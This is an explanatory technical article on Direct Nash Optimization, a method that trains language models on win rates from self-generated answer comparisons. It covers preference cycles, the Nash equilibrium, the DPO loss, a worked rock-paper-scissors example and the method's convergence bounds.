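# Direct Nash Optimization: training a language model on its own win rates

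## Preference games, win rates and the contrastive loss

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers, most of which the model wrote itself. In each round, the current model writes several answers to every prompt in a large batch. A stronger model, such as GPT-4, rates these answers along with one that it wrote itself. Training uses the pairs in which one answer scored well above the other, and shifts probability towards the better answer and away from the worse one. The next round repeats these steps with the updated model and new prompts.

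Rosset, Cheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the method in *Direct Nash Optimization* in April 2024. Their largest run trained a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model picks the better of two responses. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on two other models for *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, published in November 2026. They knew of no earlier independent re-implementation.

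The "Nash" in Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) comes from game theory. The exact form of the algorithm approaches the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models compete to give the preferred answer. "Direct" recalls Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier training method whose loss the practical version of DNO uses almost unchanged.

### Scores, and what they cannot represent

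Here x is a prompt and y is a response. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is called a *policy*, π, when viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The theory treats a response as a single move, which an annotator judges only when it is complete.

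The raw material is a set of comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, and a verdict on which is better. The usual way to learn from them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assumes that a hidden score lies behind the verdicts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard form of this assumption, every response has a score r(x, y), and the probability that y wins against y′ is

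P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

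Scores cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose that most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A set of scores would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Such a cycle can arise even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. If a third of the annotators rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox.

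Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, if there are no exact ties, some set of scores puts every majority winner above its loser if and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle. They also proved that, when at least three annotators draw their rankings independently from a broad family of distributions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. One cycle anywhere among the responses is enough to count, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. In their simulation with three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produced a cycle.

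In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often cycles occur when the annotator is a language model. For each trio of models, they had a judge compare the answers to the AlpacaEval prompts in pairs, and counted the prompts on which the three verdicts were inconsistent. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, and the share was highest when the three models were closely matched. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23%. Some of this is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer for its place in the prompt. When the verdicts were averaged over all prompts, no cycles remained between whole models. GPT-4-Turbo was also the annotator in the 2024 DNO experiments, so these results are fairly direct evidence about the preferences used there, and they suggest that cycles occur but are uncommon.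 The closely matched case is probably the relevant one, because most of DNO's candidates come from a single model.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether such inconsistency is just noise around one underlying ranking. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Even with the wording and the order of the options held constant, they found more inconsistency than any single ranking with independent noise could generate. They tested whether, when A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Preferences can fail this test, and so rule out Bradley-Terry, without containing a cycle. Cycles also appeared. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete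 over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

### The preference game

The alternative is to drop the scores and work directly with comparisons. A *preference function* P(y ≻ y′ | x) gives the probability that response y is preferred to response y′ for prompt x. It can take any value between 0 and 1, provided that P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1. A response compared with itself therefore has probability one half, and preferences can form cycles. In practice, the function might be a panel of people or a language model prompted to choose the better answer.

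Preferences between responses can be extended to policies by averaging. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′ when prompts are drawn from a distribution ρ and responses from the two policies. This defines a game in which one player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), and the other picks π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The game is symmetric, so neither role has an advantage.

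A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Here both players can make the same choice, a policy π* that solves

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

which is to say the policy whose result against its most awkward opponent is as good as possible. Social choice theory knows it as the *minimax winner*. No other policy beats it more than half the time.

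Some policy always wins at least half the time on average against every other policy, even when preferences form a cycle and every single response loses to some other. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives a short argument for this using von Neumann's minimax theorem. By that theorem, when players may randomise, the highest win rate the first player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate to which the second player can limit them. In a symmetric game this value must be one half, so some mixed policy guarantees at least that against any opponent.

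In the voting example, the mixed policy chooses each of A, B and C with probability one third. Against an opponent who always answers A, it ties when it draws A, wins one time in three when it draws B, and wins two times in three when it draws C, so its average win rate is one half. An opponent who always answers B or always answers C does no better.

Liu and colleagues showed that the equilibrium need not be a mixture of responses. Without ties, it is a single response exactly when one response beats each of the others by majority, which can happen even if the others form a cycle. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that when a score does explain the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises that score, so nothing is lost by using the game in those cases.

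Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the equilibrium is desirable even when preferences form a cycle. Their example is a population of three types of people whose combined preferences over three responses are cyclic. If the types are almost equally common, a policy that maximises a fitted score puts all its probability on one response, and a tiny shift in the population makes it jump to another. The equilibrium keeps each response's probability near one third and changes smoothly as the population shifts. This is a good argument for questions of taste or opinion, but it is weaker when the cycle comes from an unreliable judge, because a policy that hedges between the judge's inconsistencies has not obviously learned anything. The one-half guarantee also holds only under the preference function P, so if P favours long answers, the equilibrium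 will too.

### Staying close to a reference, and the DPO loss

Both RLHF and DNO limit how far a policy may move in one stage of training, and both measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt,

D_KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π′(y | x)].

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π′. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. A policy that gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.37 from one that gives each 0.5, but the divergence in the other direction is 0.51.

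RLHF in its classic form has two stages. It fits a reward model, usually another neural network, to the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Then it uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts, where π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model before this training, and β > 0 sets the price of departing from it. Without the penalty the policy could wander off to responses unlike any the reward model has seen, where its scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

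Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

It is the reference policy with each response reweighted according to its score, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the equation can be turned round to express the score in terms of the policy:

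r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Bradley-Terry uses only differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and in such a difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here y_w is the preferred response of a pair, y_l is the rejected one, and E is the average over the training triples (x, y_w, y_l). The policy in training is π, while π_ref stays fixed. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began, and β scales this into a score. The sigmoid σ turns the difference in scores into the probability the policy implicitly assigns to the recorded preference, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss therefore combines reward learning and policy optimisation into a single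 classification task, predicting which of two responses won, with the language model's own probabilities serving as the classifier.

At the start, π equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it also falls if both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Pairs that the implicit scores rank wrongly get the most weight in the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model degenerate.

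DPO still assumes Bradley-Terry, so it too cannot represent cyclic preferences. Swamy and colleagues proved that for some preferences, the minimax winner is not the optimum of either reward-based RLHF or DPO. Their example has three options and an uneven equilibrium, such as 40%, 40% and 20%. From a uniform reference policy, optimising a fitted score can only lead to one option, an even split between two, or an even split among all three. They added a qualification relevant to DNO, that DPO or RLHF might approach the minimax winner on average if run repeatedly, each time on fresh comparisons between the current policy's own responses.

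### Where the responses come from

Whether comparisons are fresh depends on how training collects them, and Rosset and colleagues distinguish three regimes. *Offline* training, such as DPO in its original form, uses a fixed set of responses and never samples from the model as it changes. It is stable and takes little compute, but the dataset becomes less informative about the model's current mistakes as training proceeds. In *purely on-policy* training, the latest policy generates a small set of responses, training updates the parameters immediately, and the next step needs new responses. This keeps the data current but requires constant switching between generation and training.

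DNO uses *batched on-policy* training, which falls between offline and fully online training. It samples a large set of responses from the current policy, trains on the whole set, possibly for several passes, and then samples again from the new policy. Rosset and colleagues concede that the label is loose, since their batches also contain a teacher's answers, but most of the data come from the current policy. The delay between rounds may do little harm. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues in which updating the response generator only every few steps did about as well as fully online training, and far better than offline training.

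Earlier methods also aimed at the equilibrium. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, trains a policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. In its exact form, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with an added KL penalty. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), from Swamy and colleagues, samples several attempts from one policy, rewards each by its share of wins against the others, and converges to the minimax winner on average. Rosset and colleagues judged both methods hard to scale because they need a steady supply of fresh samples and, when implemented faithfully, must update the policy and a changing reward on different timescales, which makes them hard to tune.

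That judgement rests more on argument than measurement, because the 2024 experiments didn't run either method. The earlier work had also done little testing on language models. Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising text, while Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks and left generative models to later work. DNO keeps SPO's reward, which is a response's expected win rate against the current policy, but replaces the reinforcement learning step with a DPO-style loss over a large batch.

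## The exact update: fitting a policy to its own win rates

The exact form of DNO, Algorithm 1 of the 2024 paper, repeats two steps. It calculates how often each possible response would beat the current policy, then fits a new policy to those win rates. Rosset and colleagues start it from the uniform policy, which gives every response the same probability, and return an equal mixture of all the policies it passes through. Nobody could run this on a language model, because the first step needs the win rate of every possible response to every prompt, and a uniform policy would produce random strings of tokens. The practical version approximates the exact algorithm, whose logic is easiest to follow in a game small enough to solve by hand.

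### The win-rate reward

Let π_t be the policy at the start of iteration t. The *win-rate reward* of a response y to a prompt x is

r_t(x, y) = E_{y′ ∼ π_t(· | x)} [P(y ≻ y′ | x)],

the probability that y beats a fresh response from the current policy, averaged over the responses that policy might give. It always lies between 0 and 1. Its average over the policy's own responses is exactly one half, because a policy can only tie with itself.

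DNO takes this reward from SPO. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a dynamic reward model, one that depends on the policy. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, which is fixed for each response, a win rate changes with the opponent. DNO can therefore give every response a single number in each round and still allow for preferences that form a cycle.

Rock, paper, scissors has such a cycle. There is only one prompt, so x can be dropped. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Suppose the current policy π_1 plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. The rewards are then

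- rock: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45
- paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65
- scissors: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

Paper does best because half of its opponents are rock. Scissors does worst for the same reason, even though it always beats paper. The example starts from an uneven policy because the uniform policy is already the equilibrium of this game, so every reward would be 0.5 and the update would leave the policy unchanged.

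### The target policy

The next policy should do well against the current one without moving too far from it. That is the KL-penalised objective of RLHF with new entries. The reward is now r_t, the reference policy is π_t, and η takes the place of β:

E_{y ∼ π}[r_t(x, y)] − η D_KL(π ‖ π_t).

Averaged over prompts, the first term is P(π ≻ π_t), the rate at which π beats the current policy. The maximiser has the same form as before:

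π\*_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) exp(r_t(x, y)/η) / Z_t(x),

where Z_t(x) = Σ_y π_t(y | x) exp(r_t(x, y)/η) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rosset and colleagues call π\*_{t+1} the *soft policy iteration target*. Policy iteration, in reinforcement learning, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. A hard version would jump straight to the response with the highest reward, while the soft version only shifts probability towards responses that did well. When each prompt gets a single complete response, as Swamy and colleagues note, soft policy iteration reduces to Hedge, an algorithm from 1997 for repeated decisions.

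With η = 0.5, the first step of the example looks like this:

| Response | π_1 | Reward r_1 | exp(r_1/η) | π_1 × exp(r_1/η) | Next policy π_2 | η log(π_2/π_1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.500 | 0.45 | 2.460 | 1.230 | 0.443 | −0.060 |
| Paper | 0.300 | 0.65 | 3.669 | 1.101 | 0.397 | 0.140 |
| Scissors | 0.200 | 0.40 | 2.226 | 0.445 | 0.160 | −0.110 |

The fifth column sums to Z_1 = 2.776, and dividing each entry by this total gives the next policy. Paper becomes more likely and the other two less likely, though rock remains the most common choice. A response gains probability when its reward exceeds η log Z_t, which is 0.510 here. This threshold is never below one half, so a response can win slightly more often than it loses and still become less likely.

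The size of the step depends on η. With η = 0.05, a single update would give paper 97% of the probability. With η = 5, the policy would barely move, to about (0.495, 0.309, 0.196). Rosset and colleagues call η the learning rate, which is confusing because a larger value means a smaller step. Tsai and colleagues point out that η is also different from the learning rate of the optimiser that adjusts the network's parameters. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, write the same update with η multiplying the win rate, so a larger η means a larger step in their notation.

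One exact step can change the balance between two responses only so much. Dividing the target probability of y₁ by that of y₂ removes Z_t, and taking logarithms gives

log [π\*_{t+1}(y₁ | x) / π\*_{t+1}(y₂ | x)] − log [π_t(y₁ | x) / π_t(y₂ | x)] = [r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂)] / η.

The left side is the change in the log-odds of y₁ against y₂. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the change can be at most 1/η in either direction. For η = 0.5 the limit is 2, so one step can multiply the odds by at most e², or about 7.4. In the example, the odds of paper against scissors rise from 1.5 to 2.47, a factor of 1.65.

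This caution slows learning when a good response starts out rare. If the response is a million times less likely than a poor one, it needs at least seven steps at η = 0.5 to become equally likely, however decisively it wins. A response with probability zero stays at zero, because the update only multiplies existing probabilities.

### The reward that a policy implies

Z_t(x) is as impossible to compute here as the constant in DPO, and DNO gets round it with the same rearrangement. Any candidate policy π, whether or not it is the target, implies the reward

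r_{π,t}(x, y) = η log [π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] + η log Z_t(x).

If a response has become more likely under π than under π_t, its implied reward is high. When π is the target, the implied reward equals the true win rate for every response. Rosset and colleagues therefore use regression to find the policy whose implied rewards match the measured win rates. The exact solution is the target policy, so nobody has to construct it directly.

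*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows a related equivalence for an online version of DPO that refits to all the comparisons collected so far. With exact optimisation on the same data, fitting a reward and then deriving the policy from it gives the same sequence of policies as fitting the policy directly.

Equation 10 of the 2024 paper mistakenly omits the logarithm from the constant in the implied reward, giving it as η Z_t(x) instead of η log Z_t(x). The paper's derivation of the policy-gradient objective repeats the omission, but Tsai and colleagues restore the logarithm in their restatement. In the example, the printed equation would give implied rewards of 1.33, 1.53 and 1.28 instead of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.40. The error does not affect the method, because it raises all three rewards by 0.88 and the algorithm uses only the differences between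 them.

For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels, as it does in DPO:

Δ_π(x, y₁, y₂) = r_{π,t}(x, y₁) − r_{π,t}(x, y₂) = η log [π(y₁ | x) / π_t(y₁ | x)] − η log [π(y₂ | x) / π_t(y₂ | x)].

Everything on the right is the probability of a particular response under a particular model, which a language model can compute by reading the response through once. The quantity to match is the true difference in win rates,

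Δ\*_t(x, y₁, y₂) = r_t(x, y₁) − r_t(x, y₂).

For paper against scissors, Δ\* is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. The new policy's values in the last column of the table differ by the same amount, 0.140 − (−0.110) = 0.25, as they should.

### The loss

DNO passes both differences through the sigmoid and measures the mismatch by cross-entropy:

ℓ = −σ(Δ\*_t) log σ(Δ_π) − σ(−Δ\*_t) log σ(−Δ_π).

The next policy π_{t+1} minimises the average of ℓ over the sampled triples (x, y₁, y₂). The second term of ℓ is the first with the two responses swapped, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

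For paper against scissors, the target probability is σ(0.25) ≈ 0.562. Training begins with π equal to π_1, so Δ_π is zero, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ_π is σ(Δ_π) − σ(Δ\*), which starts at −0.062, so gradient descent raises the probability of paper relative to scissors. The slope reaches zero at Δ_π = 0.25, where the prediction matches the target. Above 0.25 the slope is positive, so gradient descent lowers Δ_π. The minimum loss is 0.685, only slightly below the starting value, because an outcome with probability near one half remains uncertain even when that probability is predicted perfectly.

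The target has the form of a Bradley-Terry probability, but it compares the win rates of paper and scissors against the policy. Paper has the higher win rate, so DNO's target favours it, even though paper never beats scissors and a DPO dataset that recorded the direct comparison would list scissors as the preferred response. The sigmoid only puts both differences on a common scale, and the algorithm doesn't assume that a hidden score explains the preferences. Since win rates differ by at most 1, the target always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, which becomes awkward when the practical version replaces it with a hard label of 1.

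The sigmoid makes the fit sensitive to noise in the win rates. Suppose we estimated the rewards of paper and scissors from a single opponent drawn from π_1. Half the time the opponent would be rock, and the estimated difference would be 1. Otherwise it would be −0.5. These estimates average to the correct value, 0.25, but their sigmoids average 0.554, so a policy fitted to them would learn a difference of 0.22. Squared error on the raw differences would avoid this bias, because the best fit to a noisy number is then its mean. REBEL, a method from the same period that Wu and colleagues discuss alongside DNO, regresses on relative rewards this way. With exact win rates, as Algorithm 1 assumes, both losses have the same minimiser.

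### Where the pairs come from

Rosset and colleagues let the two responses in a pair come from any two distributions, which may follow the current policy or be fixed in advance. They argue that this choice does not change the regression's target. The loss on each pair is smallest when Δ_π = Δ\*, and the target policy meets this condition on every pair at once, so it minimises the average loss however the pairs are weighted. Sampling paper against scissors ten times as often would give errors on that pair more weight, but the target policy makes no errors on any pair.

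This argument works only if the training pairs cover all the responses. If training in the example compared only rock with paper, the loss would fix the odds between those two at about 1.12 to 1 but leave the probability of scissors undetermined. A policy that played scissors 90% of the time, rock 5.3% and paper 4.7% would fit the data perfectly. Adding comparisons of paper with scissors would fix the odds between those two as well. Together, the two odds determine the odds between rock and scissors, and because the probabilities must add up to one, they determine all three probabilities.

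The same gap exists in DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while behaving arbitrarily on responses outside the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO then has no guarantee on the objective it is meant to optimise. DNO's loss also depends on the policy only through log-ratios on sampled pairs, so the same warning applies to DNO. RLHF has an advantage here because its KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, and so penalises a policy that drifts to responses the reference would never give.

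The policy class, meaning the set of policies that the model can represent, must also contain the target, a condition called realizability. For example, a model might only be able to raise or lower rock and paper together, relative to scissors. The correct differences from scissors are 0.05 for rock and 0.25 for paper, but this model has to use one number for both. The number it learns then depends on which comparisons are sampled. It learns 0.05 from rock against scissors alone, 0.25 from paper against scissors alone, and about 0.15 from an even mixture of the two.

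*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a more damaging example for DPO, in which data is unlimited and every pair is represented. The fitted policy moves in the desired direction, in the opposite direction, or perhaps not at all, depending on how often each pair appears. A large language model is far more flexible than these toy policies, but it uses the same parameters for every prompt and response, so it may not be able to match all the win rates at once. Even when both conditions hold, the choice of pairs affects how accurate the fit is for a given amount of data.

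### The policy-gradient route

The more usual way to approach the target is to push the policy towards it by minimising D_KL(π ‖ π\*_{t+1}). Substituting the formula for the target gives

η D_KL(π ‖ π\*_{t+1}) = −E_{y ∼ π}[ r_t(x, y) − η log (π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) ] + η log Z_t(x).

The last term does not depend on π, so this amounts to maximising the penalised win rate from which the target came. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF, optimises an objective of this form. With exact optimisation and a rich enough policy class, it would reach the same policy as the regression, but the two methods have different requirements during training.

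This objective averages over responses from π, the policy being trained. Each gradient step changes π, so responses sampled earlier gradually stop representing it, and the method needs fresh ones. DNO's loss instead uses pairs from distributions that stay fixed during the iteration, and π affects the loss only through the probabilities it assigns to the responses in those pairs.

Policy gradients also need a baseline. The gradient of the objective is

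E_{y ∼ π}[ ( r_t(x, y) − η log (π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − b(x) ) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where the baseline b(x) may be any number that does not depend on the response. It leaves the average gradient unchanged but can greatly reduce the noise. At the first step of the example, with no baseline, the bracket is simply the reward: 0.45 for rock, 0.65 for paper and 0.40 for scissors. All are positive, so whichever response happens to be sampled becomes more likely, including rock and scissors, which ought to lose ground. The errors cancel only over many samples.

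Wu and colleagues identify η log Z_t(x), in the notation used here, as the best possible baseline. Subtracting its value, 0.510, from the three signals gives −0.060, 0.140 and −0.110, the changes in the last column of the table. Once the policy reaches the target, the bracket is zero for every response and the sampling noise disappears. But this baseline contains the sum that nobody can compute, so the algorithm has to estimate a substitute. Rosset and colleagues point out that this takes more samples from the current policy.

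Another complication is that the reward depends on the policy. If the opponent is always the latest policy, every update changes the win rates, so the policy, the baseline and the reward all have to change together. In control tasks, Swamy and colleagues scored each new attempt against a short queue of recent ones and passed the result to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They note that language models need several samples per prompt instead of this queue, because responses to different prompts can't be compared.

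DNO holds the opponent π_t fixed for a whole iteration, so the rewards stay constant and the fit is an ordinary supervised learning problem. DNO needs new samples only at the next iteration, when a new opponent changes the win rates.

Wu and colleagues take a middle course with SPPO, which is a different method from SPO. They also sample once per iteration, but they fit each response separately, using squared error to match its log-ratio to (r_t − ½)/η. This replaces the unknown η log Z_t with one half, which is close to the true value of 0.510 in the example, but at η = 0.05 the true value would be 0.59. The advantage is that the loss directly trains each response to become more or less likely. A pairwise loss like DPO's controls only the gap between two responses, which Wu and colleagues consider a particular weakness when pairs are scarce. The exact form of DNO avoids this problem because,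 with full coverage, the gaps between all the responses determine every probability. A practical run can still have the problem because it uses only a handful of responses per prompt.

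## What is proved about a single update

An exact DNO step would produce the target policy, and training produces a fitted policy that approximates it. Rosset and colleagues prove that the target beats the current policy by at least a known margin, and that the fitted policy is close to the target if there are enough training pairs and they are drawn from a suitable distribution.

### The target beats the current policy

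The target π\*_{t+1} maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − η D_KL(π ‖ π_t). The current policy scores exactly 0.5 on this objective, because it ties with itself and its divergence from itself is zero. The maximiser must score at least as much, so

P(π\*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 0.5 + η D_KL(π\*_{t+1} ‖ π_t),

with the divergence averaged over prompts. Rosset and colleagues stop at this bound, but a short calculation gives the exact improvement. By the formula for the target, every response to a prompt satisfies

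r_t(x, y) = η log [π\*_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] + η log Z_t(x).

Averaging both sides over the target's responses gives P(π\*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = η D_KL(π\*_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + η log Z_t. Averaging over the current policy's responses gives 0.5 = −η D_KL(π_t ‖ π\*_{t+1}) + η log Z_t, which also explains why the threshold η log Z_t is never below one half. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z_t:

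P(π\*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = 0.5 + η D_KL(π\*_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + η D_KL(π_t ‖ π\*_{t+1}).

In the rock, paper, scissors example with η = 0.5, the new policy's win rate against the old one is 0.443 × 0.45 + 0.397 × 0.65 + 0.160 × 0.40, or about 0.521. The two divergence terms contribute 0.0108 and 0.0105 to the improvement. The bound includes only one of them and gives 0.511, so it leaves out about half of the improvement, as it generally does when the step is small. Always playing paper would win 65% of the time against the old policy, an improvement of 0.15, compared with 0.021 for this small step.

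For small steps, the improvement is roughly the variance of the win-rate reward across the current policy's own responses, divided by η. Here that is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A policy whose responses all have the same win rate therefore cannot improve. This is the desired behavior at an equilibrium, but it also applies to a model that gives the same bad answer every time.

The improvement is also measured against only one opponent, the previous policy. With η = 0.05, the update produces a policy that plays paper 97% of the time and beats its predecessor 64% of the time. No response beat the old policy more than 65% of the time, but scissors would beat the new one 97% of the time. Whether repeated updates converge is a separate question.

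Tsai and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies only to comparisons with the previous policy, under the preference function P and on prompts from the training distribution. It does not imply that benchmark scores rise in every round or that the student overtakes a fixed teacher. In their abstract, Rosset and colleagues suggest that monotonic improvement helps the model surpass even a strong teacher such as GPT-4, but the proof does not involve a teacher.

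The paper also calls the guarantee exclusive to batched on-policy training, because offline training has no defined way to iterate and a single gradient step of a fully online method may not get near the target. But the identity is a property of the target, so any method that reaches the target has the same improvement. The improvement depends on how closely training approaches the target.

### How close the fitted policy comes

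Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper answers this for one iteration. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_{x ∼ ρ}[ D_TV(π_{t+1}(· | x), π\*_{t+1}(· | x))² ] ≤ O( C_t R_max² log(|Π|/δ) / N ).

The symbols are as follows:

- π_{t+1} is the fitted policy, π\*_{t+1} is the target, and ρ is the distribution of prompts.
- D_TV is the total variation distance, the most by which two policies can disagree about the probability of any set of responses. It runs from 0 to 1. Between π_1 and π_2 in the example it is 0.097.
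- N is the number of training triples (x, y₁, y₂).
- Π is the policy class, and |Π| is the number of policies in it, which the proof takes to be finite.
- δ is the probability of an unlucky sample for which the bound fails.
- R_max is a limit on how far log [π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] can be from zero for any policy in the class.
- C_t is the *concentrability coefficient*, which is large when the training pairs poorly represent the responses that matter.
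- O(·) hides a constant factor.

Turning this into a statement about win rates costs an error term. A win rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so replacing the target with the fitted policy can lower it by at most the total variation distance:

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ P(π\*_{t+1} ≻ π_t) − E_{x ∼ ρ}[D_TV(π_{t+1}(· | x), π\*_{t+1}(· | x))].

In the example, the target's advantage is 0.021, so this inequality guarantees an improvement only if the fitted policy is within 0.021 of the target, about a fifth of the current policy's distance from it. Because the theorem bounds the squared distance by a multiple of 1/N, halving the bound on the distance takes four times as many pairs.

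The bound is uninformative if we take its numbers literally. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has so many possible settings that log |Π| is about 78 billion, far more than the number of pairs in any DNO experiment. The right-hand side would then be well above 1, which total variation cannot exceed. Rosset and colleagues note that similar results hold for infinite classes, where another measure of complexity replaces |Π|. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how the error depends on the source of the data.

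### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires realizability for every policy that training might produce, because each policy has its own target and the policy class must contain it. Tsai and colleagues point out that nothing ensures this for a neural network. If the target is outside the class, more data cannot remove the resulting error. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption for a related family of methods, but they drop it near the equilibrium because a finite class cannot contain an endless series of ever smaller updates.

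Boundedness means that no policy in the class makes any response far more or less likely than the current policy does. Rosset and colleagues defend this assumption as unusual but reasonable, because a developer can measure and control these log-ratios. The log-ratios can still be large for long answers. If each token of a 500-token response becomes 5% more likely, the log-ratio of the whole response is about 24, and R_max² is nearly 600.

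Concentrability compares errors in two places. Let g(y) = log [π\*_{t+1}(y | x) / π_{t+1}(y | x)] be the error of the fitted policy on a response, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distributions that supply the two responses in a training pair. Then

C_t = E_{y₁ ∼ π\*_{t+1}, y₂ ∼ π_{t+1}}[(g(y₁) − g(y₂))²] / E_{y₁ ∼ μ₁, y₂ ∼ μ₂}[(g(y₁) − g(y₂))²],

with both averages also taken over prompts. The numerator measures the error on responses that the target and the fitted policy would actually give. The denominator measures it on the kind of pairs used in training.

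Suppose the fitted policy in the example gets the odds of rock against paper right but is slightly wrong about scissors. Only pairs with exactly one scissors reveal this error. Two draws from the current policy form such a pair 32% of the time, and two draws from near the target do so 27% of the time, so C_t is about 0.84. If the sampler plays scissors only 1% of the time, 2% of pairs reveal the error and C_t is about 14. The same guarantee then requires 16 times as many pairs. If training compares only rock with paper, no pair reveals the error and C_t is infinite.

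This version of C_t depends on the fitted policy, so nobody can know it before training. The formal theorem therefore uses the worst case over all fitted policies and targets that could arise.

### From training loss to distance

The proof starts from the loss. Algorithm 1 uses exact win rates, so if the class contains the target, the fitted policy matches the true win-rate difference on every sampled pair and can be wrong only on pairs outside the sample. Standard results limit the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) to the order of log(|Π|/δ)/N. The printed proof instead applies this limit to the log-likelihood, which satisfies it trivially because it is always negative, but the next step depends on the limit for the excess loss.

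Pinsker's inequality uses the excess loss to bound the squared error of the policy's prediction. If z = σ(Δ\*_t) is the target probability for a pair and ẑ = σ(Δ_π) is the policy's prediction, then (z − ẑ)²/2 is at most the excess loss. For paper against scissors at the start of training, (z − ẑ)²/2 is 0.0019 and the excess loss is 0.0078.

The proof must then convert probabilities back to rewards. The sigmoid flattens out at both ends, so two quite different rewards can give almost the same probability. However, true win-rate differences lie between −1 and 1, and R_max limits the implied differences, so the reward gap is at most a fixed multiple of the probability gap. Stretching the rewards beyond this range would increase the multiple, which matters when the practical version rescales them.

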